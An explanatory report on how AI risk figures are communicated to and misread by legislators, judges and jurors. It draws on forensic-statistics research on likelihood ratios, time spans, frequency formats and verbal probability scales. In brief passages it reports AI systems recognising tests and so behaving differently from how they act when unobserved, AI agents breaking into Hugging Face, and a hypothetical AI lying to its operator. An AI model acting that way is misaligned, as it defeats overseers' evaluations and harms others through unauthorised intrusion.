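# Communicating AI Risk Estimates to Legislators, Judges and Juries

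## AI risk estimates, the people who receive them, and how misreading is measured

An AI risk estimate is a statement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some harm, from a cyberattack to human extinction. Legislators, judges and jurors now receive such estimates, and most of them have no training in probability. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an injunction against five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups told the court that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

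A judge who reads that sentence has to work out what kind of number it contains and what, if anything, follows from it. Psychologists have studied for decades how jurors and judges handle such numbers, though almost always in evidence from DNA profiles, fingerprints and shoeprints. Their main concern is distortion, which occurs when a recipient misunderstands what an estimate means or what conclusions it supports. If two senators both understand a 25% risk but disagree about whether to tolerate it, their disagreement is not distortion.

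### Forecasts, evaluation results and confidence

Amodei's figure is a forecast, one person's degree of belief about something that has not happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small forecasting nonprofit, gave another forecast to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his talk, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed at "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that AI companies will have automated AI research. Kokotajlo thinks this technical milestone is dangerous, but his figure is not the chance of a catastrophe, and a senator who wrote down "50%, 2028" might later misremember it as that.

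An evaluation result records what a tester measured, usually a frequency. For example, an AI system might lie to its operator in 6 of 200 trials, or 3%. Other results take different forms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and spoke at the same hearing, reported in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude, when asked to speed up the code for training a small model, made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Accepting those figures requires no view about the future, but they apply only to that task and those dates, so any claim about risk needs further assumptions.

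*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect benchmark scores (marks on standard sets of test tasks) to estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues state bluntly that a benchmark score is not a measure of risk. They treat risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. With invented numbers, 200 attempted attacks a year, a 1% chance of success and $5 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $10 million a year. A test of an AI system's hacking skill bears most directly on the 1%. Experts still have to judge how much a given score should change that figure, and whether AI also changes the number of attackers or the damage.

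Confidence is how sure an expert is of a forecast or an evaluation result, and it can differ between two forecasts with the same probability. Another hour of research won't change someone's 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but it might greatly change a 50% estimate that AI research will be automated by 2028. Kokotajlo acknowledged this uncertainty when he said "I personally would guess". He also had little confidence in evaluation results as a guide to later behaviour. He told the senators that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their conduct in tests will soon be almost no evidence of what they do in new situations. His example was the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, despite having "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations".

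Murray and colleagues give this example of a useful claim: if an AI system scores above some level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The claim combines an evaluation result (the score), a forecast (the damage) and a level of confidence in that forecast (90%). A hurried listener could easily hear it as "a 90% chance of a billion-dollar disaster", which is a different claim and may be false when the original is true.

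### What each recipient has to decide

Legislators choose general rules. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senator Josh Hawley asked at the September hearing why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that a former researcher gave this estimate to the New York City Council, which was weighing a package of AI bills. To make such choices, legislators need to know how much a proposed rule would lower the risk, and at what cost, as well as how large the risk is. A legislator could rationally vote for a cheap reporting duty at a risk of 1% and against a moratorium at 25% if the moratorium would not work.

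A judge often encounters the estimate earlier, when deciding whether expert evidence is reliable and relevant enough for a jury to hear. For this decision, known as gatekeeping, it hardly matters whether the estimate is 2% or 40%. The judge needs to know how the expert reached it and whether the method has any record of being right. When considering a request for an injunction, however, the judge has to ask how serious and imminent the threatened harm is. The San Francisco plaintiffs also present Amodei's 25% estimate as something close to an admission, by the head of a company they are suing, that the company knows its product is dangerous. A judge could accept it as evidence of what Anthropic's chief executive believes but give it no weight as a measurement of the risk.

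Jurors decide what happened in a particular case and who is responsible for it, including whether an AI system caused a loss and whether the company took reasonable care. A forecast about the future of AI is only weakly relevant to causation, though it may be relevant to what the company foresaw. Jurors need an expert to give them some idea of how much a piece of evidence should change their opinion about the disputed fact.

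### Bayes' rule and the effective likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule supplies that idea in exact form. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one hypothesis is relative to another before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

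Suppose a juror must decide whether an AI agent or an employee deleted a company's records, and initially thinks there is a 20% probability that the agent did it. An expert then testifies that the deletion left a pattern in the logs that appears in 90% of deletions by agents and 15% of deletions by people. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15, or 6. Multiplying the juror's initial odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. The expert supplies only the likelihood ratio, so another juror who began at 1% should end just below 6% after hearing the same testimony.

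Suppose the first juror, after hearing the expert, puts the probability at one in three, which is odds of 1 to 2. Dividing these posterior odds by the prior odds (½ ÷ ¼) gives 2. This is the juror's effective likelihood ratio, the weight the juror actually gave to testimony with a strength of 6.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, built their review of 17 papers around the effective likelihood ratio, and the effective ratios they report are mostly well below the ones presented. The measure separates the weight people give to evidence from the opinion they started with, but it is less good at showing why that weight is low. In one of the reviewed experiments, participants who thought better of the expert's testimony also had higher effective ratios. A juror who hears "6", suspects some exaggeration and settles on 2 has understood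 the expert. Few of the experiments that produced the existing figures can distinguish this kind of disbelief from misunderstanding, so Morrison and colleagues want researchers to also ask participants what their odds would be if they took the expert's figure at face value.

Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers asked their questions. In seven of the 17 papers, the expert's ratio concerned only whether a trace came from the suspect, but the researchers asked about guilt. A person can accept that the shoe matches and still doubt that its owner committed the crime. Scales that allow only whole percentages from 1 to 99 also limit how large a change participants can report. The largest, from 1% to 99%, is an effective ratio of 9,801, so a participant who fully accounted for a ratio of one million could not report the full change. When participants start from even odds, the correct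 posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so researchers cannot tell whether a participant updated correctly or mistook the ratio for the posterior odds.

### Five indicators of comprehension

Effective ratios are only one way to test for understanding. The psychologist Kristy Martire and her colleagues sorted the tests researchers have used into five indicators. The definitions below follow the ones Morrison and colleagues quote, and the failures described are only illustrations.

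| Indicator | Definition | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Giving equal weight to evidence of equal strength | Fearing a risk of "1 in 1 million" more than one of "0.0001%", which is the same number |
| Sensitivity | Giving more weight to stronger evidence and less to weaker | Reacting alike to a likelihood ratio of 5 and one of 5,000 |
| Coherence | Responding to evidence logically, without known fallacies | Taking a slight sign that an AI system is unsafe as a sign that it is safe |
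| Ability | Applying the evidence or the principle to a new problem | Following the expert's worked example but not managing the next one |
| Orthodoxy | Changing one's belief by the amount Bayes' rule requires | Moving from 20% to 33% when the ratio calls for 60% |

The two figures in the first row come from slides by Martire. The indicators differ greatly in difficulty. A person can meet the sensitivity indicator by noticing that a big number is bigger than a small one, while orthodoxy requires something close to arithmetic. Eleven of the papers in the review used sensitivity, nine used orthodoxy, and nine used coherence. Only three seemed to test ability, and after a closer look Morrison and colleagues doubted that even those did.

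For AI forecasts, orthodoxy is harder to measure than consistency or sensitivity. To score orthodoxy, a researcher must compare answers with a correct likelihood ratio, and there is no agreed ratio for evidence such as a chief executive's stated belief that AI may go very badly. Researchers can test the other two without knowing which forecast is right. They can test consistency by wording one forecast in two ways, and sensitivity by showing one group of legislators a figure of 2% and another group 20%.

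### How a mock-jury experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from mock jurors, people who read, hear or watch trial evidence and then give a verdict or a probability. The researchers write up a case, for instance a burglary with a shoeprint at the scene. Participants learn the background and, in the better designs, state how probable they think it is that the suspect left the print. Then comes the expert's testimony, and this is the part the researchers vary. Martire's slides show one shoeprint finding in four wordings:

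- the suspect's shoe made the impression;
- there is strong support for the proposition that it did;
- a different shoe would have left the same evidence with a probability of 1 in 1,000;
- the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect's shoe made the impression.

Afterwards, participants state their probability again and often answer questions about what the testimony meant. If the groups differed only in the wording they received, researchers can attribute any difference in their answers to it.

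Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, ran a typical experiment of this kind. They recruited 541 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them either DNA or shoeprint evidence. An expert stated the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, in words, or as a random match probability, the chance that a random person would match the trace. They also varied the strength between 100 and one million.

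In all but two of the 17 papers, participants read the testimony, whereas jurors mostly listen to it. Some researchers come closer to courtroom conditions. Samantha Springer, of the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, describes an experiment whose participants listened to a full mock trial. The written format is less of a drawback for legislators, who receive both spoken and written testimony. Kokotajlo, for example, gave the senators a five-minute talk and a longer written statement.

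Online samples are cheap and large, but participants who are not paying attention give the same odd answers as those who do not understand. In every reviewed study, people answered alone, whereas juries and committees deliberate. A member who understands the number might correct the others, but one who is confidently wrong might equally persuade them, and these experiments cannot show which happens more often. The answers also do not send anyone to prison or pass a bill, so participants have less reason than a juror to work through a ratio, and less reason to hold back for fear of convicting an innocent person. It is hard to say in which direction this biases the results.

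These faults generally distort absolute figures more than comparisons. If a tenth of the sample is inattentive, the share is probably similar in every group, so a difference between two wordings can still be detected. A claim that an exact percentage of jurors make a given error deserves much less trust.

### Where AI forecasts differ from forensic evidence

Forensic experts testify about past events, such as whether a suspect's shoe made a print, so an experimenter can write a case with a fixed answer. No fact yet makes a forecast of AI catastrophe right or wrong, and the single eventual outcome will provide little evidence of whether 25% was a good estimate.

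Forensic probabilities and AI risk estimates also have different origins. A DNA expert can calculate a random match probability from data on how common each genetic feature is. Murray and colleagues found very little data on harm directly traceable to AI, so they used structured expert judgement. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities for novel or rare catastrophes. Forensic experts use judgement too, so the difference is one of degree. Morrison and colleagues cite research in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were wrong by an average of 20 percentage points.

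Juries and legislatures also make different kinds of decisions. A criminal jury finds one person guilty or not guilty and does not expect to revisit the verdict, whereas a legislature makes policy for everyone and can phase it in, amend it or repeal it. The San Francisco case falls somewhere between. The plaintiffs have sued five named developers, but they want a freeze on new models, as AP reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026), and such an order would have much of the reach of a statute.

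## The event, the time span and the form of the number

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give three readings of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, that the forecaster expects rain for about 40% of the day, or that it will definitely rain, but over only about 40% of the area. The second reading makes at least a shower that day almost certain.

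This confusion is more likely with AI risk figures, because nobody has daily experience of the event that would correct a misreading. A legislator or judge needs to know what would have to happen, by when, and under what conditions, such as whether governments intervene. They also need to know the unit, which might be one conversation with an AI system or everyone's use of it over a year. When a speaker omits one of these, each listener makes their own assumption, and they may not notice that their assumptions differ.

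### Evan Hubinger's 10%

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts.

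Hubinger's wording is fairly complete. The event is that AI kills all humans, the period is ten years, and 10% is a minimum. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone but used "I" when putting the chance above 10%, which makes the number a personal estimate. Hubinger states no condition, so the number is most naturally read as an overall chance that already allows for any safety work and regulation in the meantime.

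Journalists changed nearly all of these elements within days. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left the decade out of its headline but included it in the first sentence, which lamplighter (2026) copied to the forum Drudge Retort under the same headline. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced both the probability and the decade with the vague word "soon". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years in the headline but dropped "more than". The article's short description also left out the decade, and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. In a television interview that OPB carried, a speaker paraphrased the estimate as "We think", which presents one person's opinion as a group's.

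Lack of space does not fully explain this, because Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* fitted the minimum, the event and "in the next 10 years" into one headline. These examples are too few to show how common each change was, but a council member who saw only headlines could easily miss the period.

### Converting between periods

The size of the error depends on which period the reader supplies. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself ten times. If the ten-year risk is 10%, that chance is 0.9, so

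r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year.

The answer is slightly above 1% because a catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once. Ten successive yearly risks of exactly 1% add up to 9.6% rather than 10%. The same formula gives the other conversions:

| If "10%" means | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
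| 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 10% in a century | 0.11% | 1.05% | 10% |

A reader who sees "10%" with no time span could therefore remember the number correctly and still believe that the chance of extinction in the next ten years is anywhere from about 1% to 65%.

Stating the wrong period does similar damage. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) merged two posts in its headline, attributing Hubinger's 10% to Coxon and attaching Coxon's deadline to it, although the summary below the headline keeps the two researchers' statements separate. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over the decade from September 2026 implies about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies about 2.4% a year, and about 22% over Hubinger's ten years.

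Forecasters who seem to agree may also be using different periods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to governments that there is a 10% chance AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. That is about 0.5% a year, half the yearly rate that Hubinger's minimum implies. Zeteo reports that in September 2026 Hinton again put the chance of extinction at 10%, but it mentions no period.

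All these conversions assume a constant risk, which few AI forecasters would accept. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the current risk low. If the risk were zero for five years and constant after that, the same ten-year total of 10% would mean about 2.1% a year in the last five years. A city council deciding whether to act now or wait two years would want to know which pattern the forecaster had in mind, but it cannot work that out from the total.

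### Dario Amodei's 25%

Amodei's figure has neither a defined event nor a time span. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer on stage in Washington in September 2025 asked for his "p(doom)", slang that Axios explains as the probability that things go south with AI, and specifically that it destroys humanity. Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

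It is reasonable to treat this as an extinction estimate, because the question was about doom, Amodei answered it with a number, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already reported that Amodei saw a 10–25% chance of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. But Amodei objected to the term and chose vaguer words. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so they seem more like a rough division of the future into good and bad than an estimate for a defined event.

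If "really, really badly" covers extinction along with other disasters, Amodei's estimate of the chance of extinction can be no higher than 25% and may be much lower. For example, if extinction accounts for one-fifth of that 25%, his estimate is 5%. The reported answer does not include that fraction.

Reporters have attached their own events to Amodei's 25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* says the phrase means scenarios large enough to threaten societal systems, including badly misused AI and "runaway outcomes". Windows Central applied the 25% to job losses in a headline and to "AI dooming us all" in the article. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Amodei accurately but sets his words beside Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, as if the two were comparable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is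 more careful and warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control.

A judge reading the November 2026 complaint in San Francisco could easily conclude that Amodei puts the probability of human extinction at 25%. In the second paragraph, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that AI companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, "including the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". In the eighth, they correctly quote Amodei's 25% as part of the support for that allegation. They then add that the threat, according to Amodei, includes a large-scale biological attack, but they take this from a Reuters story of July 2023, more than two years before he gave the figure.

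### Wider events and unstated conditions

The effect of a definition is clearest when researchers ask the same people about several definitions, as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did in a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gives the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a "catastrophe", in which at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years, experts said 20% and superforecasters 9%. The broader definition raised both estimates and reduced the ratio between them from six to about two, so the claim that "experts are six times as worried" holds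 only for extinction.

FRI later brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups' forecasts of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart. The gap narrowed to 10 points (40% against 30%) when the question covered the next thousand years and counted major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction.

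The sceptics' answers also show that mechanically converting a probability from one time span to another can misrepresent someone's view. Spread evenly, 30% over a thousand years would be nearly 3% by 2100, but Karger says the sceptics' forecast for 2100 was 0.1%. The 30% covers a broader event, which may account for some of the difference, but Karger attributes much of the disagreement to timing, since the sceptics expect the danger to come later.

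Conditions can change a figure just as much. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely "unimpeded AI development" was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. A person who answers 50% has not predicted a 50% chance of extinction. Disempowerment counts too, and the person may expect governments to impede development. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that development goes unimpeded, and that the risk otherwise is 5%. Their overall estimate for the combined event is

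(0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 5%) = 23%.

For a legislator, the two conditional figures are more useful than the 23%. The difference between 50% and 5% is how much this person thinks impeding AI development would reduce the risk, which the overall figure doesn't show.

### Risk per use and risk per year

The unit matters most for systems that people use very often. Imagine a chatbot that has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing some serious harm in any one interaction, and suppose people have 2 billion interactions with it a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one such harm during the year is

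1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000,000)^2,000,000,000 ≈ 18%.

If 20 million people share those interactions equally, each has 100 a year and a personal risk of about 1 in 100 million. A company could tell a parliamentary committee "1 in 10 billion", a user could say "1 in 100 million", and a regulator could say "18%". All three would be describing the same system correctly.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one flaw in a widely used model can cause many failures at once. In the extreme case, either every interaction in a year causes harm or none does. The chance of any harm that year then falls to 1 in 10 billion, but if it happened there would be 2 billion harms. The expected number of harms is 0.2 a year both in this case and under independence. Giving the expected number, and whether failures are likely to cluster, therefore depends less on the assumption than giving "18%" does.

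Forensic scientists face the same ambiguity. Koehler, in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence* (1996), considered a DNA profile that occurs in one person in a billion. A randomly chosen person had a 1 in a billion chance of sharing it, but the chance that at least one of the 5.5 billion other people then on Earth shared it was 99.6%.

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the "probability of an occurrence of harm" and the harm's severity, but does not specify whether the occurrence is harm in one interaction or harm at some point in a year. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the first reading usually gives a low probability and the second a much higher one, because risk accumulates across users and over time. They apply this to small harms as well, since thousands of social media posts may affect a user's mental health a good deal even if each post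 affects it very slightly.

The choice matters because the Act places heavier duties on riskier systems and leaves part of the assessment to the companies. The provider of a system in a listed sensitive area, such as the administration of justice, can avoid the high-risk category by showing that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest figure. A provider could even collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk under the Act, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would let a regulator see the 1 in 10 billion and the 18% together, though it would not settle which unit is right.

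### Percentages, frequencies and the images they call up

Even when the event, period, condition and unit are fixed, the form of the number affects how people react. The psychologists Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor tested this in 2000 on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose work includes judging whether patients are dangerous. Some read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to a "Mr Jones" would commit an act of violence after leaving hospital. Others read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. In the first group 41% refused to discharge Mr Jones, compared with 21% in the second. The researchers' explanation was that "20 out of 100" led clinicians to form a frightening image of twenty violent people, whereas "20%" remained an abstract quantity attached to one patient.

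These were professionals judging a familiar kind of risk, so there is little reason to expect legislators to be unaffected. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews wider research with similar results. People generally see a risk as lower when it is given as a percentage than when it is given as the equivalent frequency. They also see it as lower when the frequency has a small top number, such as 1 in 20, than when it has a larger one, such as 5 in 100.

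With DNA evidence, frequencies can have the opposite effect and make the evidence against a defendant seem weaker. In Koehler's 1996 experiment, 256 jury-eligible people read about a rape case with a DNA match. When the expert said that about 1 person in 100 (or 1,000) would have the profile, participants' average estimate of the probability that the defendant was the source was 65%. When the expert used the roughly equivalent likelihood ratio, saying that the match was 100 (or 1,000) times more likely if the defendant was the source, the average was 75%. Guilty verdicts rose from 21% to 35%, although that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The form of the evidence affected these participants more than its strength did, since a tenfold change from 100 to 1,000 made no detectable difference.

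Koehler later proposed the explanation that people find a match less convincing when they can easily imagine others who would match by coincidence. In experiments published in 2001, Koehler compared saying that a suspect who had not left the trace would have a 0.1% chance of matching with saying that 1 in 1,000 people in Houston would match. The second wording persuaded people less. In a city of two million, it brings to mind about 2,000 other possible sources.

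In both lines of research, frequencies seem to make people imagine cases, and the effect depends on who they imagine. Imagining a violent patient makes Mr Jones look more dangerous, while imagining an innocent stranger with the same DNA profile makes the defendant look less guilty.

Some AI evaluation results fit this pattern well. "The system lied in 6 of 200 conversations" makes a listener likely to picture six lies, and will probably sound worse than "3%". A forecast of extinction is harder to put in this form, because nobody can picture ten ruined worlds out of a hundred, and the experiments with patients and DNA do not show how people would react if asked to. Stating such a forecast as a frequency could also mislead people by suggesting that someone had counted cases. For evaluation results, it is easy to follow the 2023 review's advice to give both forms ("3%, or 6 of 200 conversations")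 and avoid comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. An official comparing two systems can then read "10 in 10,000" and "1 in 10,000", instead of having to remember that 1 in 1,000 is a larger risk than 1 in 10,000. Frequencies also help people reason from a test result to its cause.

### Answer formats in surveys of AI risk

The form of the number also affects the estimates people give. In other parts of their study, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians to estimate the risk themselves. Clinicians whose answer scale offered more choices among small probabilities judged the same patients less likely to cause harm, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect.

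FRI found a far larger effect in the general public. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, researchers showed people from the same sample a list of ten probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from AI was then 1 in 30 million. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe the tournament itself, in which experts and superforecasters argued for four months without either side much changing the other's mind.

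The first answer, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. An event with a 2% chance is a little less likely than tossing five heads in a row, and one with a 1 in 30 million chance is about as likely as tossing 25 in a row. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites the result as a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude, or nearly a factor of a million.

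FRI changed two things at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Asking for a percentage may lead people to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. A list that includes rare events, such as being killed by lightning or becoming president, may lead people to give very small probabilities. Researchers could separate the two effects by presenting the same list in percentages, or by asking for "1 in X" after showing only common events. Until they do, neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% should be treated as the public's real opinion. Most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and based their answer on the format and examples they were given.

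Experts' estimates may be steadier because many experts have already thought about a figure, but nobody has run the same comparison on them. Their answers do change with other changes of format. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about future milestones in two ways. Some gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and others gave the chance that it would be reached within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two sets of answers did not agree, even though both questions were about the same underlying belief. Karger acknowledges more generally that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

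Some critics want no numbers at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, responded to Hubinger's post by arguing that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has for AI extinction. Gold wants people at AI companies to describe how things could go wrong and leave out the "made-up" figure. The FRI survey gives this objection some support, at least for estimates from the public. But leaving out the number would not tell readers which event or period a warning covers, and a headline still attached 10% to Coxon's warning, which had no number. Karger favors numbers because lawmakers who debate these risks already assume they are large enough to matter, and a stated figure lets others see and dispute that assumption.

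Anyone who quotes a survey median to a legislature should also quote the question. "The public thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will wipe us out" leaves out the year, the sample and the answer format. A fuller version would say that 912 college graduates, when asked for a percentage, gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, and that people from the same sample gave a median of 1 in 30 million when they answered in a different format.

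Saying how the answers were spread also helps. The research group Rethink Priorities found that US respondents gave a median estimate of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, but the most common answer was around 1%. A legislator who heard only the median might think that most Americans put the risk close to 15%.

Comparisons between groups that answered in the same format are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. When asked for percentages, FRI's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, the public 2% and AI experts 3%. That order may stay the same in another format, but only if the change affects all three groups in roughly the same way, which no one has tested.

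## Words that stand for probabilities

Many people who assess risks for governments and courts give no numbers, and instead write that an outcome is "likely", a risk is "low", or a test gives "strong support" to a claim. Such words suit an assessor who has a rough opinion but no data to calculate with. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

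### How a verbal scale works

A verbal scale tries to prevent this by giving each phrase a numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses these seven main terms:

| IPCC term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
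| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for words in climate reports overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Other institutions use different ranges. American intelligence agencies have used "likely" for 55–80% since 2015, so a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report.

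Forensic scales look similar but grade likelihood ratios instead of the probability of an outcome. Morrison and colleagues reproduce a scale based on European guidelines:

| Phrase | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| No support for either hypothesis | 0.5–2 |
| Weak support | 2–10 |
| Moderate support | 10–100 |
| Moderately strong support | 100–1,000 |
| Strong support | 1,000–10,000 |
| Very strong support | 10,000–1,000,000 |
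| Extremely strong support | Over 1,000,000 |

The lower rows would surprise most people. The log pattern that should move a juror from 20% to 60% confidence that an AI agent deleted a company's records has a likelihood ratio of 6, so an expert using this scale would call it "weak support". A juror who hears that phrase could easily dismiss the evidence or even count it against the claim. Psychologists call the second reaction the weak-evidence effect.

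Morrison and colleagues call the match between phrases and numbers arbitrary because whoever writes the scale decides it. Under the European guidelines, experts should decide on a number first and then look up the phrase. An expert who starts with the phrase has nothing to check it against and may choose one that is too strong. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* calculated likelihood ratios from tests of firearms examiners and concluded that the examiners' usual wording may overstate the strength of their evidence.

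### What readers take the words to mean

A scale helps only if readers know and use it. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Many answers fell outside the official ranges, even among participants who could consult the IPCC's table. In 2014 Budescu and other colleagues published a repeat of the work with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If legislators do the same with AI risks, they will take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than the writer meant, and "very likely" a smaller one.

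Putting the range beside the words worked better. In the 2014 study, it brought readers closer to the IPCC's meaning and increased agreement between speakers of different languages. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. Without a guide, participants' answers matched the intended meaning 32% of the time. With the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Showing the ranges in a separate window, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference, so a glossary at the back of a risk report will probably do little for a busy committee member.

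How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people attach a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest a higher probability when it describes human extinction than when it describes a chatbot outage. But people also attach a lower probability to a phrase when they think the event is rare, and human extinction has never happened. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for AI.

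Forensic phrases produce a similar pattern. Eldridge, in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, reviewed the research and concluded that jurors tend to put the phrases in roughly the right order but vary widely in what they take each one to mean. Thompson, Grady and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived strength of forensic scientists' reporting statements about source conclusions*, asked lay people which statement in each of many pairs seemed stronger, and calculated a ranking from their choices. Busey and Klutzke had members of the public and fingerprint examiners place statements along a line, from the most support imaginable for a common source to the most imaginable for different sources. Both methods show which phrases people find stronger and roughly how much stronger, but not whether a juror would treat "strong support" as a likelihood ratio of 10 or of 10,000.

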